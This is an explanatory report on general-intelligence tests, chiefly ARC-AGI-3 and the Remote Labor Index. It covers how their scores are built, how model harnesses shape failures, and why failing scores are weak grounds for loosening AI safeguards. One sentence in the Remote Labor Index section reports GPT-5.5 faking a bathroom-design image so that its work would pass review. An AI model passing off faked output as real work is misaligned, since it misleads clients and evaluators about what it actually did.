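# What Failure on General-Intelligence Tests Shows About AI Systems, and Whether It Can Guide Safety Design

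## General-intelligence tests and the argument from failure

Researchers use general-intelligence tests to judge how close an AI system is to human-like general ability, as opposed to skill at one task. They usually compare the system to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. When a system fails such a test, commentators often claim that the failure shows which ability the system lacks and why. Some then conclude that a system without general ability does not yet need certain safety protections.

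The argument from failure can start from a test such as ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds such tests, released in March 2026. It is a collection of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player presses a few keys or clicks on a cell, watches what changes, and has to work out from that what counts as winning. ARC Prize tried the games on members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco, paying them for the session plus $5 for every game they finished. It kept a game only if at least two people out of about ten finished it on first sight. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

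The leading AI models did far worse. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives their scores at release on games kept from the public: 0.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.1% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Yet models of this generation were already writing professional software through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

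ARC Prize puts the human score at 100%, which means that people can solve every game but does not describe a typical person. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that all ten players finished one public game, while only two of fourteen finished another. The machine scores also depend on the number of moves, so a model that solves a game in too many moves gets little credit. ARC Prize nonetheless read the gap between human and machine scores as proof: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, instead emphasizes that the models scored low because the test "strips away their biggest advantages".

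### Four families of test

The oldest family of tests relies on conversation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is which, while the man tries to cause a wrong answer. Turing proposed putting a machine in the man's place and seeing whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Because the messages are typed, looks and voices don't affect the decision, and only intellectual capacities count.

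Later organisers simplified the game into a machine trying to pass for a person. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the likely terms of the $100,000 Loebner Prize, for which a program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation. Turing did not think failure would show much. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise lose because it thinks differently from a human. He called this a very strong objection to the test, and his only answer was that it would stop mattering if some machine did play well.

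Tests of physical and paid work came much later. In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in the magazine PC World that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. According to MIRI, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-authors turned this prediction into a test, in which a robot must go into an average American home, identify the coffee machine, figure out the buttons and find the coffee in the cabinet. A robot that fails lacks the everyday competence that lets people make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Goertzel also suggested a harder version, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

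The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* classes the coffee test as a special case of a broader proposal by Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI. In 2005 Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that programs can do. The examples in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and computer programmer. He required only that machines be capable of the jobs, not that employers hand them over, because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway. In his view, real human-level AI would be able to automate most of the tasks that people do for pay, so a system that cannot do most of them falls short. MIRI's essay leans towards this test, though it expresses doubt that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs.

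Tests that measure a range of cognitive abilities come from human intelligence testing. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised a scale that compared French schoolchildren with others of their age. Psychologists later questioned whether intelligence is a single capacity, since one person's skills can vary a good deal between domains. Adams, Arel and colleagues applied the approach to machines in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They thought human intelligence was too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure, so they drew a map of abilities with axes from two theories of child development and placed seven test scenarios on it as milestones between infancy and adulthood. Failing a scenario on such a map shows roughly how far a system has progressed.

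The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, argued that the designers of tests for humans assume that test takers share the basic features of human intelligence. Machines do not, so a low score on any test battery borrowed from psychology may not mean the same thing for a machine as it does for a child.

The ARC tests belong to the newest family, which uses novel puzzles. In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and published puzzles to go with the definition. The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task is unique and requires only very basic knowledge, such as the persistence of objects and simple geometry. Memorised facts should therefore not help, and a failure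 should point to weak reasoning rather than missing information.

ARC-AGI-3 keeps these principles but replaces the static grids with games, so the test taker must also explore, choose a goal and plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous year's competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and presents the new one as a way to identify what AGI still requires. This is a more specific claim than Wozniak or Nilsson made. A robot might fail in the kitchen because of a weak gripper, but the ARC puzzles require almost no knowledge and no physical skill, so ARC Prize attributes a model's failure to the lack of a particular mental ability.

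### Two inferences: from a failing score to a safety decision

Anyone who bases a safety decision on a failing score makes two inferences. The first is that the system failed because it lacks some ability. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC tests, concludes from low AI scores on a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 that even systems good at static puzzles "lack the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". Adams and colleagues had reasoned in much the same way about Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Watson wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered, and they took this as one sign among several that such systems lack the common sense of a typical five-year-old.

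How much a failure shows depends on the harness, the software around a model that determines what it sees, what it can remember and which tools it has during a test. A team at Duke University built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that let a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. In its official runs, ARC Prize gives every model the same few lines of prompt and no tools. ARC Prize calls this using no harness, although even this minimal set-up is a harness in the wider sense defined above.

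Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance, whether through prompts, tools, a larger budget or further training. ARC Prize deliberately does little of it because it wants to see how a system handles a problem nobody has prepared it for. Its human players had no coaching either. It is hard to tell whether failure under these conditions shows a missing ability, but even if it does, the safety argument has a further weakness.

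The second inference is from the missing ability to a choice of safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm, such as limits on who may use a model, monitoring, human approval of its actions, refusals, or security against theft. Developers can get more direct evidence for choosing safeguards from dangerous-capability evaluations, in which testers check whether a system could do a specific harmful thing, such as carry out a cyberattack. Many developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Laws can set such thresholds too.

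Failing a puzzle test does not by itself show that a model is too limited to do serious damage, or that stronger safeguards can wait. Even if the failure shows that the model cannot learn in unfamiliar situations, the conclusion follows only if the damage in question requires that ability, and a score on a puzzle game is no evidence that it does.

ARC Prize's own account of AI gives a reason to doubt the argument from failure. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current reasoning models cope badly with novelty but make automation possible in any domain where the underlying model has enough knowledge and there is an exact signal of whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions, and so does much of computer intrusion, since an attempt to break into a system either works or does not.

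A model could therefore lack what ARC Prize thought it lacked in March 2026 and still be useful to an attacker, who would supply the goal and could do much of the exploring. In that case, the conclusion about safeguards would be wrong even though the diagnosis was correct.

A missing ability can also be a reason for more protection. Suppose a model that acts on its own in a company's computer systems is poor at working out what people want in unfamiliar surroundings. That weakness is a good reason to have a person approve its actions before they take effect. A manager reassured by the failing score might wrongly remove the approval step, even though the test was accurate.

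AI has not needed general ability to affect the world. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports the view of computer scientists Ben Recht, José Hernández-Orallo and Amelia Hardy that AI has already had major effects on society, good and bad, without any consensus on whether AGI is near. Its examples include scientists who use AI to design potential medicines and students who have chatbots do their assignments.

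### The asymmetry between failing and passing

Many advocates of these tests hold that failing shows a system is not AGI, but passing does not show that it is. Nilsson's argument supports the first claim, since he held that human-level AI would be able to automate most paid tasks. Adams and colleagues call the features they want in test tasks and environments "necessary (if not sufficient)" and good for ruling out most narrow systems at the outset. ARC Prize takes failure as proof that AGI has not arrived, and it has responded to progress on each version of its test by building another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap between current AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target".

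The history of chess shows why passing a test counts for so little. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. IBM's Deep Blue later defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Newell and his co-authors had already noted that there might be a trick to chess, as the wheel is a trick for getting about without legs, and that people would learn little about human thought from a machine built on it. ARC Prize has a similar worry about the first two versions of its own test. It suspects that leading models did well partly because their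 training had included large numbers of similar puzzles.

Failing a general-intelligence test proves that a system lacks general intelligence only if every general intelligence would pass, and people fail these tests regularly. Twelve of the fourteen people who tried one of ARC Prize's public games did not finish it, though they have general intelligence. ARC Prize fairly replies that a person who gets stuck in one game is in a different position from a model that scores close to zero across dozens. That difference makes the model's failure strong evidence, but not proof, and how strong depends on what else could have caused the low score.

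Turing held nearly the opposite view. He thought success in the imitation game would be a good enough answer to whether a machine can think, while failure would leave the question open.

### The dispute over what AGI means

The main objection to this argument is that AGI has no agreed definition, so nobody can say that a system has failed to reach it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the problem an "illusion of consensus". The term is familiar enough that people assume it has a shared meaning, but researchers disagree about what it refers to and what they should be trying to build.

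Vague concepts lead to poor experiments, because testers who have not specified what they want to measure cannot show that a score measures it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical of the ARC tests in particular. They suspect that such a test becomes another leaderboard for developers to compete on, encouraged by heavy media attention.

Part of the trouble is that the meaning of general intelligence has changed. According to Science News, the term early on covered any task a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field narrowed it to tasks that a person does at a computer, and later to most of the economically valuable ones. Recht, of the University of California, Berkeley, denies that the ARC puzzles capture generality in any of these senses: "There's nothing about ARC that's general. It's so specific and weird."

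MIRI's essay argues that a provisional definition can serve until a better one comes along, since people did useful work on numbers and self-driving cars before anyone had defined either precisely. Adams and colleagues took a similar approach. They admitted that their field had no commonly agreed target and adopted Nilsson's goal as the best that researchers could agree on for now.

This defence works for a research programme, which can change its target as it learns more. It works less well for a verdict on whether a system is AGI, because the same failing score supports different verdicts under different definitions. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The scores of March 2026 came close to showing that the tested systems did not meet that definition, since the games measure how efficiently a system learns something new.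 The same scores showed little about whether the systems met the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Few jobs involve working out unexplained grid games, and the models that failed them were already doing paid programming.

The objection is weaker against a narrower diagnosis, such as "This model, in this harness, could not work out the goal of an unfamiliar game." That claim does not depend on any definition of AGI, and other researchers can check it, but it is still a claim about performance on a test. David Rein, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Science News that the benchmark results AI companies report are reasonable for comparing one model with another but "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world".

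## How the tests are built and how a failing score arises

A failing score can show that a system lacks an ability only if the test measures that ability. Interpreting the score therefore requires knowing what the test makers set out to measure and how they scored it. The ARC tests are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at one task without making it better at anything else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not evidence of that ability, because its developers may have built the skill in.

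Chollet therefore equated intelligence with efficient learning instead of skill. His definition accounts for what the system knew before it met a task and how much practice or data it then needed. It also gives more credit for skill that goes well beyond what the system has already seen. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard in a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

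Measuring this requires controlling what the test taker knows and has practised. Each of Chollet's puzzles is therefore new and needs only what psychologists call core knowledge, which he took to be close to innate in people. The puzzles also have to be easy for people, because a machine's failure on a puzzle that nearly everyone fails is little evidence of a gap between machines and people.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that Chollet's definition covers everything people mean by the word. The early ARC puzzles measured learning efficiency only indirectly, because scores depended on whether the answer was right, not on how much experience the solver needed to find it.

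### From static grids to games

The grids in ARC-AGI-1 have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and produce the whole output grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, which may involve several steps or shapes used as symbols. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

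ARC-AGI-3 gives the solver no worked examples. It shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, and the solver replies with one action. ARC Prize lists the possible actions as a reset, four direction keys, a key whose effect depends on the game, a click on a chosen cell, and an undo. Each game allows only some of these. Nothing happens until the solver acts, so quick reactions don't help.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper sets out the rules for designing the games. Designers could not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels and several mechanics, and the difficulty comes from combining things the player learned earlier. To check that two games were different enough, ARC Prize tested whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

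ARC Prize also ran programs that pressed keys at random, for up to a million steps, to make sure that a player could not pass the later levels by luck. It exempted the first level of each game, which works as a tutorial.

ARC Prize bases official scores on tasks that developers have not seen. For ARC-AGI-3, it published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps scores from them off its official leaderboard. It held back another 110 games. It uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are for its competition, and only a few partners have access to them.

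Keeping the test puzzles secret was not enough to protect the earlier versions, because the hidden puzzles resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize suspects that leading models had trained on such puzzles, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours for the numbers in a grid during a test, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. ARC Prize therefore made the private ARC-AGI-3 games harder than the public ones and different in kind.

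### One game, turn by turn

One example is the game ls20, which ARC Prize identifies only by its code because a proper name could hint at the goal. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, a blog post about an early version, reveals that the player has to reach a target with a matching colour, shape and rotation before running out of energy.

A solver new to ls20 is given none of this information, only the first frame and a list of permitted keys. It might first press "up" and compare the new frame with the old one to see what moved. If a small block has shifted, that block is probably the piece it controls. It can try the other direction keys over the next few turns.

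By then the solver may have noticed that its energy is running down. It might steer the piece to the target and find that nothing happens, which is a clue that the two have to match. It now has to discover how to change the piece, which uses up more moves. The solver also has three lives in the level, and if it loses them all, the game is over and it has to restart the level.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a restart counts as an action. Reasoning does not count, so the solver can think as long as it likes between moves. When the solver completes a level, the next one begins, and it can use what it has learned. A program choosing moves at random would win the first level of ls20 about once in 355 tries, so completing that level is weak evidence of understanding.

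### How moves become a score

ARC Prize turns these moves into a score called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It divides the number of actions that a person needed for a level by the number that the system needed, and squares the result. Under the rule that applied at the launch in March 2026, the score for each completed level was:

level score = the lesser of 1 and (human actions / AI actions)²

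If the person needed 10 actions, a system that also needs 10 scores 100% for the level, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. An uncompleted level scores zero. ARC Prize squares the ratio to impose a larger penalty on systems that try things blindly. Without squaring, the system that needed 20 actions would score 50%.

The score for a game is an average in which later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game with seven levels, such as ls20, the weights add up to 28. Level 1 is therefore worth 1/28 of the score and level 7 is worth a quarter of it. These are some of the scores that a system could get on such a game:

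| What the system does | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Completes level 1 only, with as many actions as the person | 3.6% |
| Completes level 1 only, with twice as many | 0.9% |
| Completes levels 1 to 3, with twice as many | 5.4% |
| Completes all seven levels, with five times as many | 4% |
| Completes all seven levels, with twice as many | 25% |
| Completes levels 1 to 6 with as many actions as the person, but not level 7 | 75% |

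A system that solves the whole game slowly can therefore score about the same as one that solves only the tutorial efficiently. The overall score is the average across all games, which hides even more detail. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games. It could have done so by solving one game completely in twice as many moves as a person and scoring zero on the other 54. If every game had seven levels, it could also have done so by completing only the first level of eight games at a human pace. The first result would suggest that the model can sometimes learn a whole game, and the second that it never gets past the tutorial.

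OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a six-level game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the score, so none of these models could have scored more than 4.8%, however well it played.

The cost of testing also distorts scores. A full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The system then loses the chance to play the later levels, which are worth more. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn less than 4%, but this reasoning covers only the level where the system was stopped.

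In one public game, two of eleven people could not get past level 2, but most of those who did went on to finish. ARC Prize concluded that the game was hard to get into but not especially hard overall. A system that was slow to understand such a game but would then have played it well would score almost nothing.

RHAE also counts only moves, not any other resource a system uses. ARC Prize calls this an "opinionated decision", made so that people and machines could be compared on one scale. A system loses no points for using far more computing power than a person's brain does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one run in September 2026 cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. Astra scored 62.7% in that run, which used the harness shared by all models. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

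### The human baseline

The number of human actions in the formula depends on which player ARC Prize uses as the baseline, and ARC Prize has already changed that choice. At launch it used the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder. In April 2026 it switched to the median player among those who completed the level. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the third-best player sets the baseline if four or five people complete a level.

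ARC Prize made the change because luck had influenced the old baseline. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice with no way to judge it, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution. One lucky player could therefore set a baseline that others could not meet even with perfect reasoning.

ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a system could make up for one weak level by beating the human baseline on others. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares this cap, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the scoring documentation give 115%. The difference affects only systems that beat the human baseline. ARC Prize estimated that its two changes together would raise scores by about half a percentage point.

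ARC Prize calculates the baseline separately for each level, counting only the people who completed that level. Different players can therefore set the standard in different parts of the same game, so the baseline does not describe any one person's performance.

Humans are said to solve 100% of the games because at least two people finished each one, so the figure is a poor guide to how a typical player does. In ARC Prize's data on the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Six of the thirteen people who tried the game ls20 completed all seven levels.

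OpenAI used the official records to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The company had a reason to emphasise this, since it was arguing that ARC Prize's harness had made OpenAI's model look worse than it was. But the estimate fits the completion figures, because players who did not finish would still earn credit for the levels they solved. The average for the private games may well be lower, since ARC Prize describes them as significantly harder for people too.

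A person's low score, like a model's, can have several causes, and some human failures probably had little to do with ability. Testers had 20 minutes for each game before staff prompted them to stop, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many people evidently gave up early. ARC Prize excluded some participants who skipped quickly through games, apparently to collect the $5 bonus on as many easy ones as possible.

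In *momom2's shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 accuses ARC Prize of designing its metric to guarantee high human scores and punish anything below human level. The first complaint is partly fair when people compare the 100% solvability figure with a model's RHAE score, because solvability requires only two people to succeed at each game, while RHAE penalises a model for every extra move in every game. An average tester's score of 48% would be a fairer comparison, but it is still roughly a hundred times the best model's score in March 2026, so the choice of baseline does not explain the gap at launch.

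momom2 also argues that the metric is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best human, because it gives little credit for doing better. The description is too strong, since a system with twice the human number of moves still gets 25%. It is true that the cap hides most of a system's advantage over people. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by publishing action counts. In a run with OpenAI's own memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

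It is also unclear what counts as human performance on the earlier ARC tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that ARC-AGI-1 had no proper human baseline for its hidden puzzles, which two people had tried, scoring 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people recruited online, found that for 98.8% of the public puzzles, at least one of about ten participants solved the puzzle within three attempts. This shows that the puzzles were solvable, but much less about how well any one participant did.

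For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable, but the average score was only 60%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discusses why the average is so low and considers puzzles for which only two to five of nine people found the intended answer. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% in one setting, which looks like a clear failure compared with a human score of 100% but close to ordinary human performance compared with 60%.

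### A test built from paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) follows the same idea as Nilsson's employment test. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. Most came from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The projects took these professionals 28.9 hours on average, and the median price was $200.

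Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version the professional produced. The system gets the brief and the files and must deliver a finished product. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the system's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers published only ten projects to stop developers from training on the rest.

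The automation rate includes no partial credit. A system that does nine-tenths of a project well gets the same zero as one that delivers an empty file. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 45.6% of failed projects had poor-quality work, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt files. Some of these common reasons for failure overlap. A failing score on this test therefore combines weak design skills, trouble using software and carelessness.

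When the index launched in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best system was Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8%, followed by Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These figures come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could score before the US government restricted access to the model. These results predate Astra.

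Part of the increase may come from better test conditions. At launch, the testers allowed each system $30 of computing per project. In the 2026 runs they raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each model up to 24 hours and a second AI agent to criticise its work. ARC Prize takes nearly the opposite approach. The index is meant to show what a model can do in realistic working conditions, so a weak set-up would defeat its purpose.

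The score also depends on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human ratings of older models. When it scored GPT-5.5, the automated judge accepted 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the share that human judges accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D model.

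The human standard is much higher than in ARC-AGI-3. Each project is compared with the work of a specialist in that field, and few architects could also produce an animated advertisement. A typical person would probably fail most of the index, so a low score shows that a system cannot yet replace these specialists, not that it lacks an ability ordinary people have.

The time a project takes a professional is a poor guide to whether an AI system will fail it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as that time increased. Models finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

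Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that even a high score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer's job may include finding out what the client wants, but the index leaves out work requiring direct contact with clients. The goal of each project is in the brief, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the solver has to work out the goal for itself. A model that is bad at discovering goals could fail every ARC game and still complete some paid projects. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the games and completed 4.17% of the projects.

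## Finding the cause of a failure

Opus 4.6 failed nearly all of the grid games and nearly all of the freelance projects, but the scores don't show why. The cause may be the model, the harness around it, or the scoring rule. A developer can change a harness quickly, but a missing ability may need a new round of training, and a fault in the scoring needs no change to the system.

Testers can look for the cause of a failure in the record of the run, or change part of the set-up and run the test again. In May 2026 ARC Prize read the records of its grid games and blamed the models. In July OpenAI changed the set-up, reran the games and put much of the blame on ARC Prize's harness.

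### ARC Prize's reading of the replays

ARC Prize records every move a model makes, along with its reasoning trace, the text the model produces while working out what to do. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is based on 160 replays and traces from two leading models of that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The replays came from the public games. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%.

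ARC Prize's staff wrote a winning strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer. They had the AI coding tools Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and look for where it went wrong. Then they summarised each model's errors across games, compared the two models, and checked the findings by hand. They identified three kinds of error.

The most common failure was to identify correctly what a key did without turning the observation into a rule for the whole game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move and had seen another key apply the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts into a plan and scored zero. In cn04, it had found by move 23 that it could rotate a piece and then place it. It then aimed for the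 greatest overlap between whole shapes, which was the wrong goal, and by move 60 it was treating irrelevant changes in the top row of the screen as progress.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from their training data. Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and several others appear in their traces. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, the game of matching colour, shape and rotation, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It wasted its moves testing for things that ls20 does not contain and scored zero. ARC Prize objects to the models basing a theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance, but not to analogies as such, since recalling a general idea can help a player.

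The remaining error was winning a level without understanding why. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 moves on the theory that a click teleports the active character. The theory was wrong, but it worked well enough to pass level 1. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them, never recovered, and scored 2.04% for the game. ARC Prize concluded that early progress is an unreliable sign of understanding.

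The two models failed differently. ARC Prize describes the difference in terms of compression, which means reducing many observations to one short rule. Opus 4.7 compressed too soon. It quickly found the mechanics of a level, settled on a theory and acted on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 hardly compressed at all. In the game ar25, where pieces move as mirror images, it identified the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it correctly identified the two targets and the second character but never committed to a plan based on them.

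If this account is right, developers should make Opus 4.7 less ready to accept its own theories and GPT-5.5 more ready to accept its own. No one could have inferred this from the models' scores alone, which were both below half a percent.

The evidence for it has weaknesses. AI tools did the first round of coding, and a person validated the findings. But ARC Prize's write-up does not report how many runs fell into each category or how often the person overturned the tools' reading, so "most common" is an impression. The tools could also see the right answer, which makes it easy to describe any losing run as a missed insight.

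ARC Prize's prompt could also have caused some of the wandering it saw in GPT-5.5. The model did not return its reasoning in the normal tests, so ARC Prize ran it again in a separate "analysis mode" that prompted it to describe more explicitly how it was interpreting the game and what it planned to try next. A model asked to spell out its interpretations may well produce more of them. The official score of 0.43% did not come from this mode.

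Even a complete trace may not show why a model failed. It can show that the model dropped a correct idea at a certain move, but not whether the model couldn't retain the idea or the software had deleted it.

### OpenAI's change of settings

OpenAI investigated this possibility after its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official test. The score seemed at odds with Sol's record in other games. Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed and won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training cut-off. These successes were only weak evidence, because Pokémon guides are widely available and Slay the Spire 2 is the sequel to a well-known game, but they justified checking the set-up.

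OpenAI found two features of the harness that limited the model's memory. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 by 64 cells, so at one character per cell that limit leaves room for about 42 frames, and a player on its hundredth move would no longer see how the game began.

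OpenAI replaced both features with settings it uses in its own products. With "retained reasoning", the model keeps access to its earlier thinking. With "compaction", the software summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the official harness had tested Sol under conditions it was not trained for.

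This is better evidence about causes than a set of replays, because the model and the games stayed the same while the settings changed. But OpenAI ran the experiment itself. It also published no separate score for each setting, so its report doesn't show how much of the gain came from retained reasoning and how much from compaction. OpenAI set the length limit in tokens, the chunks of text a model processes, while ARC Prize had set it in characters. OpenAI says the two limits are nearly equal for this test, because its software turns each grid cell into one token.

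The experiment does not refute ARC Prize's May diagnosis, because ARC Prize studied GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, while OpenAI tested Sol. OpenAI reported no rerun of GPT-5.5 with the new settings. The same harness may have lowered GPT-5.5's score too, but Sol is stronger and may have benefited from a memory that would not have helped GPT-5.5. The new settings also did not remove all of Sol's difficulties, since its score of 38.3% is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for an average human tester.

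The result casts doubt on ARC Prize's contrast between the two models. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could be expected to reopen questions it had already answered, as ARC Prize said GPT-5.5 did, while one that keeps its reasoning could be expected to stick to its first theory, as Opus 4.7 did. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, the difference in interfaces could explain part of the contrast between the models. Running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 again with the same kind of memory would settle this, but nobody has published that test.

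The Decoder's headline also turns a harness result into a misleading ranking by placing Sol's 38.3% above the 30.2% of Anthropic's Opus 5. Sol's figure comes from the public games, while official scores such as Opus 5's come from the semi-private ones, which are harder. In ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Opus 4.8 scores 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Because the headline's two figures come from different games and settings, they do not show which model plays better.

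### Which harnesses are fair

ARC Prize first replied that official scores use one standard approach, without settings specific to any provider, so that models can be compared fairly. According to The Decoder, Chollet then accommodated OpenAI's objection by accepting general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He ruled out any harness built to solve the test or containing knowledge of its format. He conceded that letting providers use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

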